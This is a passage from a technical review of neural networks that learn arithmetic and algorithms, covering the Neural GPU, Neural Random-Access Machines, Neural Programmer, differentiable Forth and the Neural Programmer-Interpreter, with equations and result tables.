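- **Relaxed weight sharing.** Training began with, typically, six separate sets of weights, which the network used in rotation. A penalty pulled the sets together, more strongly each time the curriculum advanced, and at the end they were averaged into one.
- **Dropout.** At every step they set a small share of the grid's numbers, between 6% and 13.5%, to zero at random. The network presumably learned to store information redundantly.
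- **Gate cutoff.** They stretched σ slightly and clipped it, so that a gate above about 0.92 becomes exactly 1.

The cutoff matters because errors compound with each update. Processing two 2,000-bit numbers takes about 8,000 updates, over which a gate stuck at 0.999 would reduce a stored number to less than a thousandth of its value unless something refreshed it.

Relaxed weight sharing had the clearest effect on multiplication. Without it, few runs fitted the training data, and none of those generalized. With it, nearly all 729 runs fitted the training data, but usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) reports a larger experiment of 7,290 trials, which trained on 20-digit binary multiplication and tested on 200 digits. Only 28 networks had an error below 1% without gradient noise,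 and 58 did with it. The perfect scores in the table therefore come from rare networks that a large search found. Averaging the outputs of five networks almost always gave perfect generalization on binary tasks.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested these techniques on 13 tasks with about 15 random seeds each. With 24 numbers per cell, 41% of runs got over 99% of much longer inputs entirely right, and with 128 numbers per cell, 53% did. Gradient noise made almost no difference. Dropping relaxed weight sharing did no harm on average and raised the larger network's share of successful runs to 62%, although an average over 13 tasks could hide a benefit for multiplication. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations, raised the share of the smaller network's runs that fit the training data from 70% to 85%, but reduced the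 share that generalized to the longer inputs from 41% to 26%.

### Failures that random tests miss

Price and colleagues then took networks that scored above 99% on long random sums and tested them on sums chosen to contain long carries. Most failed once a carry had to cross more than about 20 binary positions.

Random numbers almost never contain such a carry. A column starts a carry if both of its digits are 1, which has a probability of 1/4. It passes an incoming carry along without starting one of its own if exactly one digit is 1, which has a probability of 1/2. The probability that a carry starts at a given column and runs through k columns, counting the first, is therefore

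1/4 × (1/2)^(k−1) = 1/2^(k+1)

Price and colleagues use the rounder figure 2^(−k). Such a chain can occur in n − k + 1 places when two n-bit numbers are added, so the probability that the sum contains one is at most (n − k + 1)/2^(k+1), and very close to that bound when the bound is small. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) gives the estimate 1 − e^(−n/2^(k+1)), which also holds when such chains are common.

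| Longest carry chain | Random 100-bit sums | Random 2,000-bit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 23 | 62% |
| 20 or more | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 1,060 |
| 30 or more | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

The longest carry chain averages about log₂n − 0.67 columns, which is 6 for 100-bit numbers and only 10 for 2,000-bit numbers. A network that failed on every chain of 20 or more columns would still get about 99.9% of random 2,000-bit sums right.

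The training data have the same gap, so the network trains on hardly any long carries. Among 10,000 random pairs of 20-bit numbers, about 54 contain a carry chain of ten or more columns, and about one contains a chain of 15 or more. Price and colleagues added examples with long carries, but a carry in a 20-digit number can span at most 20 digits. The networks then usually handled carries of length 20 but still failed at 30.

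In decimal, a column passes a carry along only if its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so long carries are even rarer than in binary. Most networks became unreliable when a carry ran past about six digits. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder with 1,121 random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. About 5% reached at least 33 digits, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. The gap suggests that a few seeds led to a different and better procedure, though it too had a limit. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

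A Neural GPU that multiplied random 100-digit decimal numbers with under 1% error could also multiply 2 by 2, but it got the product wrong when 99 zeros preceded each 2. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way. Two random 100-digit numbers practically never have this form. Networks trained from different random seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging several networks removes these errors. Averaging does not fix errors on long carries, because all the networks failed on those.

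Later researchers have changed their tests accordingly. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) builds a test set with at least 500 sums for every carry length, and Papazov and colleagues include numbers made of a single repeated digit.

### Harder arithmetic

Price and colleagues trained larger networks to multiply decimal numbers by using a curriculum of number bases. With 128 numbers per cell, training failed on decimal numbers alone and when it moved straight from binary to decimal, but it worked when it went from base 2 to base 4 to base 10. Base 5 was a less helpful middle step than base 4, perhaps because a base-4 digit is two binary digits, so more of the earlier procedure carries over.

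The order of training tasks also mattered for multiplying three binary numbers. The network couldn't learn this directly. If it learned to multiply two numbers first and then three, it fitted the training data but got every longer test case wrong. It had some success on longer inputs only when it was trained on a varying number of factors. The network was also trained on 41-symbol binary expressions that mixed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. When tested on 201-symbol expressions, it got 30% exactly right, including the order of operations.

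They also tested whether the slow movement of data across the grid was limiting the network. Writing the two numbers one above the other, which brings matching digits together, made addition easier but multiplication harder. An attention mechanism that could shift blocks of data across the grid did not help.

### Diagonal gates and hard limits

In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017), Freivalds and Liepins made the network simpler and more reliable. They reduced the grid to a single row of cells with 96 numbers each, used one update per step instead of two, and dropped relaxed weight sharing. They trained on all lengths at once, with a higher learning rate.

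One of their two main changes was to let gates copy numbers from neighbouring cells. In the original design, a gate can copy a number only to the same cell at the next step. Freivalds and Liepins kept this for a third of the numbers, and had another third copy from the left neighbour and the rest from the right. Data can then travel along the row unchanged, and the convolution does not have to learn to move it.

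The other change extended the gate cutoff by replacing σ and tanh with linear functions that flatten at fixed limits, so values can be exactly 0, 1 or −1. Because the gradient beyond a limit is zero, a unit stuck there stops learning, so the training loss included a small penalty for inputs that approach or pass the limit. With the smooth functions restored, the networks still fitted the training data easily but did badly on long inputs.

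The new version reached 99% accuracy on the product of two 200-bit numbers after about 800 training steps, while the original needed about 30,000. All five runs came close to 100%, so success no longer depended on a search through hundreds of runs. The new version also learned decimal multiplication without a curriculum of bases when Freivalds and Liepins wrote each decimal digit as four bits. After training on five-digit numbers, two of five runs multiplied 50-digit numbers with under 1% error.

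These accuracies count single bits, and many long outputs had at least one wrong bit. The best of the five networks made mistakes in 19 of 1,024 products of 2,000-bit numbers, and most of the networks made a few errors even on short inputs, sometimes on examples from their own training data. The repairs made good runs common, but the learned procedure was still not exact. The test numbers were random, so these results don't show how the new version handles long carries.

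Moving data one cell at a time also remains slow. *Neural Shuffle-Exchange Networks* (2019) describes a network that can connect any two positions using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the sequence length. This network did better than Freivalds and Liepins's on long additions and sorting, but its multiplication did not extend to longer numbers. *Residual Shuffle-Exchange Network for Fast Processing of Long Sequences* (Draguns, Ozoliņš and colleagues, 2020) presents a simplified version that could multiply at about twice the training length, still short of the improved Neural GPU.

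Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, keeps the local rule but makes the cells discrete. After every step in the tests, each cell snaps to the nearest allowed symbol, so small errors can't build up, and the process stops when no cell changes. A network with 99 weights, trained on 16-bit numbers, added million-bit numbers without error, even in the worst case, where a carry crosses the entire number. That case took 1,000,001 steps, compared with 22 for random numbers. But Wei trained the network on the correct next state of each cell, whereas the Neural GPU had to learn the carry rule from finished sums.

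## Networks that choose among built-in instructions

The Neural GPU had to learn the carry rule from examples, and most runs learned it imperfectly. A designer can instead supply exact operations, such as addition and comparison, so the network only has to learn which ones to use and which inputs to apply them to. These operations stay fixed during training, unlike the sub-programs of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which are learned.

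### The Neural Random-Access Machine

Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Random-Access Machines*, gave a controller 14 fixed modules. Two of them read from and write to an external memory. The others produce the constants 0, 1 and 2, add, subtract, increase or decrease a number by one, compare two numbers, or return the smaller or larger of them.

The machine also has a few registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to M − 1, where M is the number of memory locations. The memory holds numbers in the same range, so any stored number can also serve as a pointer, meaning the address of a memory location. At each step, the controller wires the modules into a circuit. The modules run in a fixed order, and each takes its inputs from the registers or from modules that have already run. The controller also chooses which results go into the registers for the next step.

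One trained network copied an array in a memory that began 6, 2, 10, 6, 8, 9, followed by zeros. The 6 in location 0 is a pointer to the destination, and the five numbers after it have to go to locations 6 to 10. In the first step, the machine read the pointer and stored the distance from the array to its destination, 5, in a register. From then on, the controller produced the same circuit at every step. In step 4, for example, another register held the address 2. The machine read the 10 stored there, added 5 to the address to get 7, and wrote the 10 to location 7. It wrote each number twice because the address advanced only at every second step, but this did not affect the result.

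During training, all these choices are soft, and a number is a set of probabilities over the values from 0 to M − 1. A module with inputs A and B produces the result c with probability

P(c) = Σ P(A = a)·P(B = b)

where the sum covers every pair a, b for which the module's answer is c. Suppose the address in step 4 is 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. A read returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1. If the memory held plain numbers, a soft read would return their average, 9.6, which is not an address. Adding 5 to the uncertain address gives 7 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1.

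A write to address p with value a changes each location to

M_new(i) = [1 − p(i)]·M_old(i) + p(i)·a

Location 7 therefore ends up holding 10 with probability 0.81, its old 0 with probability 0.1, and 6 with probability 0.09. Address 2 sends a 10 to location 7 and address 3 sends a 6 to location 8, so neither would put a 6 in location 7. The 6 can appear there because the machine treats the location and the value as independent.

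The controller receives only one number from each register, the probability that it holds 0. This keeps the number of trained weights independent of the memory size and forces the controller to rely on the modules for arithmetic. That probability is enough to convey the result of a comparison, which is always 0 or 1. After each step, the controller outputs a probability of stopping, so it learns how long to run.

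### What it learned and what survived rounding

Kurach and colleagues trained the machine on ten tasks, using examples of inputs and their correct outputs. Three tasks involved linked lists or search trees, whose items lie at random places in memory and store the addresses of the items that follow. They then tested the networks on longer inputs, as well as a rounded version that replaced every soft choice with its most probable option.

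| Task | Largest training input | On larger inputs | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an array item; swap two items | 20 | no errors up to 50 | unchanged |
| Add 1 to every item; copy; reverse | 15 | no errors up to 50 | unchanged |
| Rearrange an array in a given order | 6 | almost no errors | unchanged |
| Find the k-th item of a linked list | 10 | few errors | fails |
| Follow a path down a search tree | 10 | few errors | fails |
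| Find a value in a linked list | 6 | many errors | fails |
| Merge two sorted arrays | 10 | many errors | fails |

Kurach and colleagues manually inspected the rounded circuits for copying and adding 1, and confirmed that they work at any length, given enough steps. This is stronger evidence than a test, and it was possible because a rounded machine with a simple feedforward controller is almost an ordinary program. With four registers, the controller can receive only 16 different inputs, so a programmer could list every circuit it can produce. Rounding also speeds up memory access, because a soft read takes about M² operations, while a rounded one takes the same time however large the memory is.

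On the last four tasks in the table, at least 70% of the answers in memory were wrong after rounding, so those networks must have depended on blends of several choices. They were also hard to find, since even with the best settings only about 11% of random seeds reached zero error, and about 1% did without gradient noise. Neelakantan and colleagues likewise found that noise increased the number of successful starting points more than tenfold on a task that required following pointers.

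Rounding still causes problems in newer systems. A differentiable logic gate network learns which of the 16 possible two-input logic functions each unit should compute, then keeps the most probable one. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) cites a circuit built this way that classified 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with fewer than 29 million gates. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reduces the loss from rounding by adding random noise to the choice of gate during training. But *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) shows that keeping each unit's most probable gate can be the wrong choice for the task, even when the soft network is the best one possible. High confidence in each gate does not always make it the right choice either.

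### Questions about tables

Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Programmer*, applied the same idea to questions about tables. One recurrent network reads the question, and another keeps track of the choices made so far. At each of four steps, the system chooses an operation and a column. For example, it may have to add up the numbers in column H, but only in rows where column C is above 50.32 and column E is below 20.21. A trained system answered this in four steps:

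| Step | Operation | Column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greater | C | rows where C is above 50.32 |
| 2 | lesser | E | rows where E is below 20.21 |
| 3 | and | none | rows selected in both steps |
| 4 | sum | H | total of H over those rows |

The training data contain the question, the table and the answer, but none of these steps. To make the choices differentiable, the system carries out every operation on every column and mixes the results. If α(x) is the weight on operation x and β(j) the weight on column j, a numerical answer is

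answer = α(count)·count + α(difference)·difference + α(sum)·Σⱼ β(j)·sum(j)

Rows can also be partly selected. The sum operation multiplies each entry by its row's weight and adds the results, and the "and" operation takes the smaller of a row's two weights. In the tests, the system uses only the operation and column with the largest weights, so a correct sequence of choices gives the right answer regardless of the table's length or the size of its numbers.

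The Neural Programmer made no errors on computer-generated questions about one-column tables. With ten columns it got 99.1% right, although 38% of the question patterns had not appeared in training. Its accuracy fell to 89% when the tables had five columns and the questions used several different words for the same operation. An LSTM reached about 80% on an easier set, with a single column of four to seven numbers between −10 and 10. Its accuracy fell to 30% when the numbers ranged from −50 to 50, whereas the Neural Programmer solved this easier task completely.

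Real questions were much harder. In *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016), a single model trained on only 10,000 examples correctly answered 34.2% of the questions in WikiTableQuestions, where the test tables were all new to it. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues found that the model often ignored important words, and they reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3% by altering the questions. Exact built-in operations don't help if the network misreads the question and chooses the wrong ones.

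### Program sketches in Forth

A programmer often knows most of a procedure and wants the network to learn only the rest. In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (2016), Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues built a differentiable version of a machine that runs Forth, a stack-based programming language. The programmer writes a sketch, a Forth program with gaps, and small neural networks learn to fill the gaps from input-output examples.

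The machine has two stacks, a separate memory, and a program counter that records which command comes next. The counter is soft as well. If c(i) is its weight on command i, and wᵢ(S) is the state that this command would produce from the current state S, then the next state is

S_new = Σᵢ c(i)·wᵢ(S)

The machine thus runs every command at every step and blends the results. To save time, Bošnjak and colleagues merged each sequence of commands without branches into a single step.

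For sorting, they supplied the loops of bubble sort, which repeatedly passes over a list and swaps neighbours in the wrong order. In the Compare sketch, the network only had to learn when to swap two numbers. In the Permute sketch, it had to learn how to rearrange the two numbers and a loop counter. For addition, the sketch moved through the columns, and the network had to compute a digit and a carry from two digits and the previous carry. It picked both from a list of possible values in the Choose sketch and wrote them directly to the stack in the Manipulate sketch.

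The scores below are the percentage of individual symbols correct on inputs of length 64 (two 32-digit numbers in the addition task). The LSTM had no sketch.

| Task and training length | More detailed sketch | Less detailed sketch | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 2 | 100 (Compare) | 100 (Permute) | 13.3 |
| Sorting, 3 | 100 (Compare) | 100 (Permute) | 13.6 |
| Sorting, 4 | 20.7 (Compare) | 7.8 (Permute) | 15.9 |
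| Addition, 2 | 100 (Choose) | 99.5 (Manipulate) | 15.0 |
| Addition, 4 | 100 (Choose) | 100 (Manipulate) | 13.5 |
| Addition, 8 | 100 (Choose) | 100 (Manipulate) | 13.3 |

The sorting networks learned from 256 examples and the addition networks from 512. These were enough because the sketches left little to learn. Two digits and a carry have only 200 possible combinations, and the Compare sketch leaves open a single yes-or-no decision. The programmer had already written the loop, so a network that filled the gap correctly could handle inputs of any length, as long as the memory was rounded during testing. These results show that a network can complete a partly written procedure, which is much easier than discovering one.

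Sorting failed when the training lists were longer. Bubble sort on four numbers takes the machine through 120 states, and training became unstable when the error signal had to pass back through all of them. Addition needs far fewer steps and didn't have this problem.

Because the whole machine is differentiable, the team could also train it together with an LSTM that read arithmetic problems written as short stories. The sketch allowed up to two operations on three numbers, and the LSTM's reading determined which operations to use. The combined system got 96% of the answers right. A network trained instead to write out the equation got 95%, or 98.5% with additional generated data.

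### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

Some methods older than gradient descent can also find a sequence of instructions that fits a set of examples. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a language for describing such a problem once and passing it to four different methods, including gradient descent. A description specifies how a machine runs a program and leaves the program itself unknown. The methods produce readable code, so this is program synthesis, but the gradient method generalizes the one used in the Neural Random-Access Machine.

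The other three methods were integer linear programming; Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints; and Sketch, a synthesis system that fills gaps in programs. The team set twelve tasks on four kinds of machine, with at most 16 examples for each task. These three methods had one attempt of up to four hours. For gradient descent, the team usually tried 120 combinations of settings, each from 20 starting points. The table gives the success rate of the best combination and the other three methods' times on eight of the tasks.

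| Machine and task | Gradient descent | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine, invert bits | 100% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Turing machine, subtract 1 | 25% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Logic circuit, add three bits | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Logic circuit, add two-bit numbers | 0% | 174 s | 355 s |
| Basic blocks, look up an array item | 50% | 14 s | 4.3 s |
| Basic blocks, subtract 1 from every item | 5% | not solved | 559 s |
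| Basic blocks, k-th item of a linked list | 0% | not solved | 5,493 s |
| Assembly code, k-th item of a linked list | 0% | not solved | 17 s |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and linear programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. The last two rows describe the same task on different machines, and Sketch was more than 300 times faster on the assembly machine than on the basic-block machine. On the basic-block machine, every instruction has to specify where to go next, while the assembly machine continues to the next line unless an instruction makes it jump.

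Gaunt and colleagues attribute the weakness of gradient descent mainly to local optima, solutions that are wrong but that no small change improves. They demonstrate this with a ring of K unknown bits. The first bit is 0 and every bit must equal its neighbours, so all of them must be 0. Suppose training has settled on 0 for one bit and 1 for the bit two places further on. If μ is the probability that the bit between them is 1, it agrees with one neighbour with probability 1 − μ and with the other with probability μ. Training maximizes

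log(1 − μ) + log μ

which is highest at μ = 0.5. The two neighbours pull equally hard in opposite directions, and the bit stays halfway. The number of such arrangements grows exponentially with K. Plain gradient descent found the right answer in every run with 4 bits, in 14% of runs with 16, and in none with 32. With noise and other aids it could handle some longer rings, but it never solved one with 128 bits. The other methods solve this problem easily.

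The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to gradient descent, because every method received only the minimum number of gates, registers and steps that a solution needs. Extra parts usually slow a solver down, but they can give gradient descent a way around a local optimum. Adding a spare gate and wire to a two-gate circuit raised the share of successful runs from 36% to 60%. Extra parts also allowed gradient descent to learn the circuit for adding three bits.

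This may partly explain why the Neural Random-Access Machine could learn to find the k-th item of a linked list, which gradient descent failed to do here. That machine runs all its modules at every step, and Gaunt and colleagues speculate that this lets it develop several possible solutions side by side. They also speculate that its neural controller makes the search easier, since it can choose a different circuit at each step.

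None of the four methods could find a program to merge two sorted lists from five examples, even in 40 hours. Gaunt and colleagues still see a role for machine learning where examples are only part of the information, such as when there is also a description in ordinary language, or where it can guide a conventional search. But the solvers were clearly better at finding programs from examples alone.

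### Modules set by hand

Leon's Modular Neural Computer consists of neural networks and an external memory. Leon avoids the search by calculating all the weights from a known algorithm, without training.

Each memory location holds one number. At every step, the controller reads a few control values, such as the current position in an array, and produces the addresses to read and write and one gate for each module. Exactly one gate is 1 and the others are 0. Every module receives the same numbers from memory, but each is built to return zeros if its gate is 0. The machine adds the outputs of all the modules. Only the module whose gate is 1 can have a nonzero output, so the sum equals that module's result.

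To find the minimum of the array 5, 3, 8, the machine uses three modules:

| Position | Active module | Numbers read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | initialize | 5, position 1 | minimum 5, position 2 |
| 2 | update | 5, 3, position 2 | minimum 3, position 3 |
| 3 | update | 3, 8, position 3 | minimum 3, position 4 |
| 4 | stop | 3 | stop signal, answer 3 |

The update module uses the identity

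min(x, y) = (x + y − |x − y|)/2

which a small network can compute exactly. Reads and writes are technically still soft, but a location next to the intended one gets a relative weight of about e^(−10,000), which a computer rounds to zero. The procedure works for any array that fits in memory, unlike the one that Leon's DNC learned.

The sorting version compares neighbouring numbers, swaps them when necessary, and sorts an array of n numbers in n(n + 1)/2 steps. One module puts a pair in order, another starts the next pass, and the third stops the machine.

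The third example is A* search, which finds a shortest path by repeatedly extending the route with the lowest estimated total length. With six modules, the machine builds the search tree in memory and finds the shortest path through a graph of seven points, which has a length of 8. This result is narrower than the other two because Leon derived the weights from the states that can occur on this graph, so a different graph would need new weights.

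Like Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, these examples are evidence about what a network can represent. Leon already knew the algorithm and built it in, so the examples do not indicate how likely training would be to find such weights. Leon suggests that an evolutionary search might discover suitable modules and connections, but has not tested this.

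## The Neural Programmer-Interpreter

Leon put sorting into a network by calculating its weights. A network can also learn a known algorithm from examples of it running. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a controller on complete execution traces of procedures such as long addition and bubble sort. The traces divide each procedure into sub-programs that call one another. Their system, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), has one built-in instruction, ACT, which moves a pointer or changes something in the environment. The network learns every other program.

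### One core and a library of programs

The controller, which Reed and de Freitas call the core, is an LSTM with two layers of 256 units. It uses the same weights to run every program. Programs differ only in their program embedding, a learned vector that the core receives at every step while the program is running. Adding a program to the library therefore means adding a vector, without enlarging the core.

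The environment depends on the task; for addition, it is a scratch pad with a pointer in each row. An encoder, a small network trained together with the core, turns the symbols under the pointers into a fixed-length vector. Each environment has its own encoder, so the core never handles digits or pixels directly. A program can also pass arguments to the program it calls. In these experiments, the arguments are always three whole numbers. In a call to ACT, for example, they specify which pointer to move and in which direction.

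Suppose e is what the environment shows, a holds the arguments, p is the embedding of the current program, and h_old is the previous hidden state. At each step the system computes

- the encoded situation: s = Encoder(e, a)
- the new hidden state: h = LSTM(s, p, h_old)
- the probability that the program should stop: r = Stop(h)
- a key for the next program: k = Key(h)
- the next program's arguments: a_new = Arguments(h)

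The library stores a key M_key(i) and an embedding M_prog(i) for every program i, and the system takes the program whose key matches best:

i* = argmaxᵢ M_key(i)·k, p_new = M_prog(i*)

This is content-based addressing, but it selects exactly one program. The keys can be much shorter than the embeddings, because a key only has to identify a program, while an embedding has to determine what the program does.

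To run program i with arguments a, the system goes through this loop:

1. Set the hidden state to zero and look up the embedding of i.
2. Encode the environment and the arguments, update the hidden state, and compute the stop probability, the next program and its arguments.
3. If i is ACT, carry out the action. Otherwise, run the chosen program, starting from step 1.
4. If the stop probability is below 0.5, go back to step 2. If not, return to the calling program.

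While a sub-program runs, a call stack holds the caller's hidden state and embedding so that the caller can later resume from them. A program can still make a call in its final step.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, built their own version because no public code existed. They emphasize that the hidden state starts from zero at every call, so it carries no information into a sub-program about what happened before the call. If the symbols under the pointers are the same, the program that adds one column does exactly the same thing in the 300th column as in the third. The calling program, however, keeps its hidden state across all its calls, so how long it has been running can still affect what it does.

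### Adding 96 and 125

The scratch pad for addition has four rows: two for the numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer. Each row has a pointer that starts in the rightmost column. The main program, ADD, alternates between ADD1, which adds one column, and LSHIFT, which moves every pointer one column left. ADD1 writes a digit of the answer and calls CARRY if the column's sum is 10 or more. CARRY moves the carry pointer left, writes a 1, and moves the pointer back.

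Reed and de Freitas published the trace that their trained network produced for 96 + 125:

| Column | Digits | Carry | ADD1 writes | ADD1 calls CARRY | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 6, 5 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Tens | 9, 2 | 1 | 2 | yes | 21 |
| Hundreds | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | no | 221 |

With an LSHIFT after each column, the sum takes 21 actions on the scratch pad. ADD itself makes only six calls, two for each column, and no sub-program takes more than four steps.

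### Training on full traces

For every step, the training trace gives the environment, the current program and its arguments, together with the correct next program, its arguments and whether to stop. Training maximizes the sum over all steps of

log P(next program | h) + log P(its arguments | h) + log P(stop or continue | h)

where each P is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. As *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) points out, this checks every function call at every level of the stack against a reference program. Since the trace supplies the right program at each step, no gradient has to pass through the choice.

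Sub-programs also keep the training sequences short. Going by the pattern of the published bubble sort trace, sorting 20 numbers takes 1,560 pointer moves plus the swaps, and the total grows with the square of the array's length. A network without sub-programs would have to learn all these steps as one sequence. In the NPI, the longest program makes 40 calls, and the network trains on each program's calls separately.

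Because some programs are harder to learn than others, Reed and de Freitas re-estimated the network's average error on each program every 1,000 training steps, then drew examples more often from the programs with the largest errors. This curriculum worked much better than the best one they had designed by hand, and it allowed one network to learn several tasks about as well as separate networks did.

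### Results on sorting and addition

Reed and de Freitas compared the NPI with a sequence-to-sequence LSTM of the same size, which reads the whole input and then writes the output. On arrays of 20 single-digit numbers, the NPI sorted almost perfectly after 8 training examples, while the LSTM needed more than 250. But each NPI training example contains far more information. Eight traces for arrays of this length include over 12,000 labelled pointer moves, while 250 sorted arrays contain 5,000 output digits.

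The test on longer arrays is more informative. Both networks trained on 64 examples of each length from 2 to 20. The LSTM failed on arrays longer than 25, while the NPI could sort up to about 60 numbers. Around that length, its pointers began to take the wrong number of steps across the array, and Reed and de Freitas suspect that the network had trouble counting. BUBBLE, the program for a sweep, calls a sub-program once for each pair of neighbours and keeps its hidden state between calls, so a longer array takes that state through more steps than it went through in training.

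On addition, the NPI trained on 32 examples of every length from 1 to 20 digits and made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. The LSTM's results depended almost entirely on how the digits were arranged:

| Network and arrangement | Length of numbers it could add |
|---|---|
| LSTM, numbers written one after the other | one or two digits |
| LSTM, numbers aligned, lowest digit first, answer at the end | barely more than 5 digits |
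| LSTM, numbers aligned, lowest digit first, each answer digit written at once | just over 2,000 digits |
| NPI | 3,000 digits, the longest tested |

The most successful LSTM was trained on twice as many examples as the NPI, but without traces. When each pair of digits and its answer were in the same place, an ordinary recurrent network did nearly as well without sub-programs. Reed and de Freitas likewise attribute much of the difference to keeping the computation local. The NPI has to create this arrangement by moving its pointers, but it learns how to do so from its traces.

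### One network for three tasks

The third task was to turn a camera around a 3D model of a car until it reached a given view. The network received the current image and the target angles, but not the current angles, and moved the camera in steps of 15 degrees. Reed and de Freitas trained one network on all three tasks and compared it with a separate network for each. They then added a program called MAX, which finds the largest number in an array. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each network got entirely right.

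| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network after adding MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 10 digits | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Sorting, 5 numbers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Camera, car models from training | 89.5 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Camera, new car models | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Maximum | – | – | 100.0 |

The single network learned 21 sub-programs with little loss of accuracy. However, the test inputs were no larger than the training inputs, so these scores don't measure how well the network generalizes to longer inputs.

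To add MAX, Reed and de Freitas froze the core and all existing embeddings and trained only two new program vectors. MAX calls BUBBLESORT and then a new program, RJMP, which moves the pointers to the right-hand end of the sorted array, where the largest number is. Freezing the core doesn't fully protect the old programs, because one of them could still call a new program by mistake. To prevent this, they included traces of the old programs when training the new vectors. Blocking old programs from calling newer ones would also work.

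### How much the designer supplies

Reed and de Freitas describe the NPI as learning to compose lower-level programs into higher-level ones. It learns to run these compositions, but people devised them. The training traces for MAX find the largest number by sorting the array and moving to the end, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network could have discovered this method.

In the addition task, the traces divide up the work and leave little to learn. CARRY and LSHIFT are fixed sequences of three and four actions. ADD alternates between two calls and must recognize when the numbers end. All the arithmetic is in ADD1, which must handle 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, the same number that the Forth sketches left to be learned. The scratch pad stores the carries and the answer, and the pointers always move one place.

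To sort, the network must also detect when a sweep has reached the end of the array and when it has made enough sweeps. The environment provides a signal that marks the ends of the array. A third pointer counts the sweeps by advancing one place after each, and by the time it reaches the end, the array is guaranteed to be sorted. The network learns to move this pointer and to stop when it reaches the end. In the version by Cai and colleagues, the environment compares the counter with the array's length and passes the network the result as a yes-or-no flag. They also had to add an end marker to the ten digits before their addition program would stop properly.

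Even with this help, the network can learn the wrong rule for stopping. Cai and colleagues trained their version of the original bubble sort on arrays of two numbers. In tests, it sorted every array of two, but only 6.7% of arrays of three and no arrays of eight. With two numbers, each sweep makes a single comparison, so the traces are equally consistent with stopping after one comparison and stopping at the end of the array. For addition, by contrast, traces of sums with up to three digits were enough for the network to add numbers of every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. To fix sorting, Cai and colleagues trained the network on traces in which programs call themselves, so that the hidden state resets before it can record how long a program has been running.

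How much the named sub-programs contribute depends on what other information the network gets. In *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), including Reed and de Freitas, say that the need for traces has limited practical interest in the NPI. They instead trained one with rewards, giving it a list of programs, rules about which could call which, and a test of whether each had succeeded. After training on lists of up to seven numbers, it sorted every test list of 20 when it could search over possible actions at test time. Without the hierarchy of programs, a network trained on lists of up to four numbers sorted 94% of lists of three, 42% of lists of four and 1% of lists of six. The shorter training lists may explain some of the failure on six numbers, but not the failure on four, since the training included lists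 of that length.

The hierarchy seems to matter less, at least for addition, when the training data show the actions themselves. Papazov and colleagues trained a controller on 250 traces of additions with numbers of at most three digits. The traces contain no sub-programs and record only the symbol the controller read, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The controller then correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest they tested. They call the NPI's additional labels "strong and unrealistic".

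### Can a frozen core run any program?

A core that truly interprets programs should be able to run a new one given a suitable embedding. MAX is a weak test of this, because it makes only two calls, and RJMP repeats one move until the end of the array, much as an existing program did in the other direction. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, observe that nobody had specified which programs a fixed core can run. They also expect difficulty because the core has to choose among all the programs in the library at every step, which gets harder as the library grows. The core also has to learn a common pattern, such as repeating something until the end of an array, separately for every program that uses it.

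Their solution comes from functional programming. A combinator is a program with blanks for other programs, and they use four:

- **seq** calls three programs in order.
- **cond** calls two programs if a condition is true and a third if it is false.
- **linrec** calls two programs and then itself for as long as a condition is true, and finishes by calling a third.
- **treerec** divides a task into smaller ones and calls itself on each.

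Small classifiers called detectors check the conditions. To make an actual program, a one-line definition names a combinator, a detector and the programs that fill the blanks. Bubble sort takes six such lines:

| Program | Combinator | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPSWAP | cond | if the first number is larger than the second, swap them |
| RSHIFT | seq | move pointers 1 and 2 right |
| BSTEP | linrec | until pointer 2 reaches the end, run COMPSWAP and RSHIFT |
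| LSHIFT | linrec | until pointer 1 reaches the start, move pointers 1 and 2 left |
| RESET | seq | run LSHIFT, then move pointer 3 right |
| BUBBLESORT | linrec | until pointer 3 reaches the end, run BSTEP and RESET |

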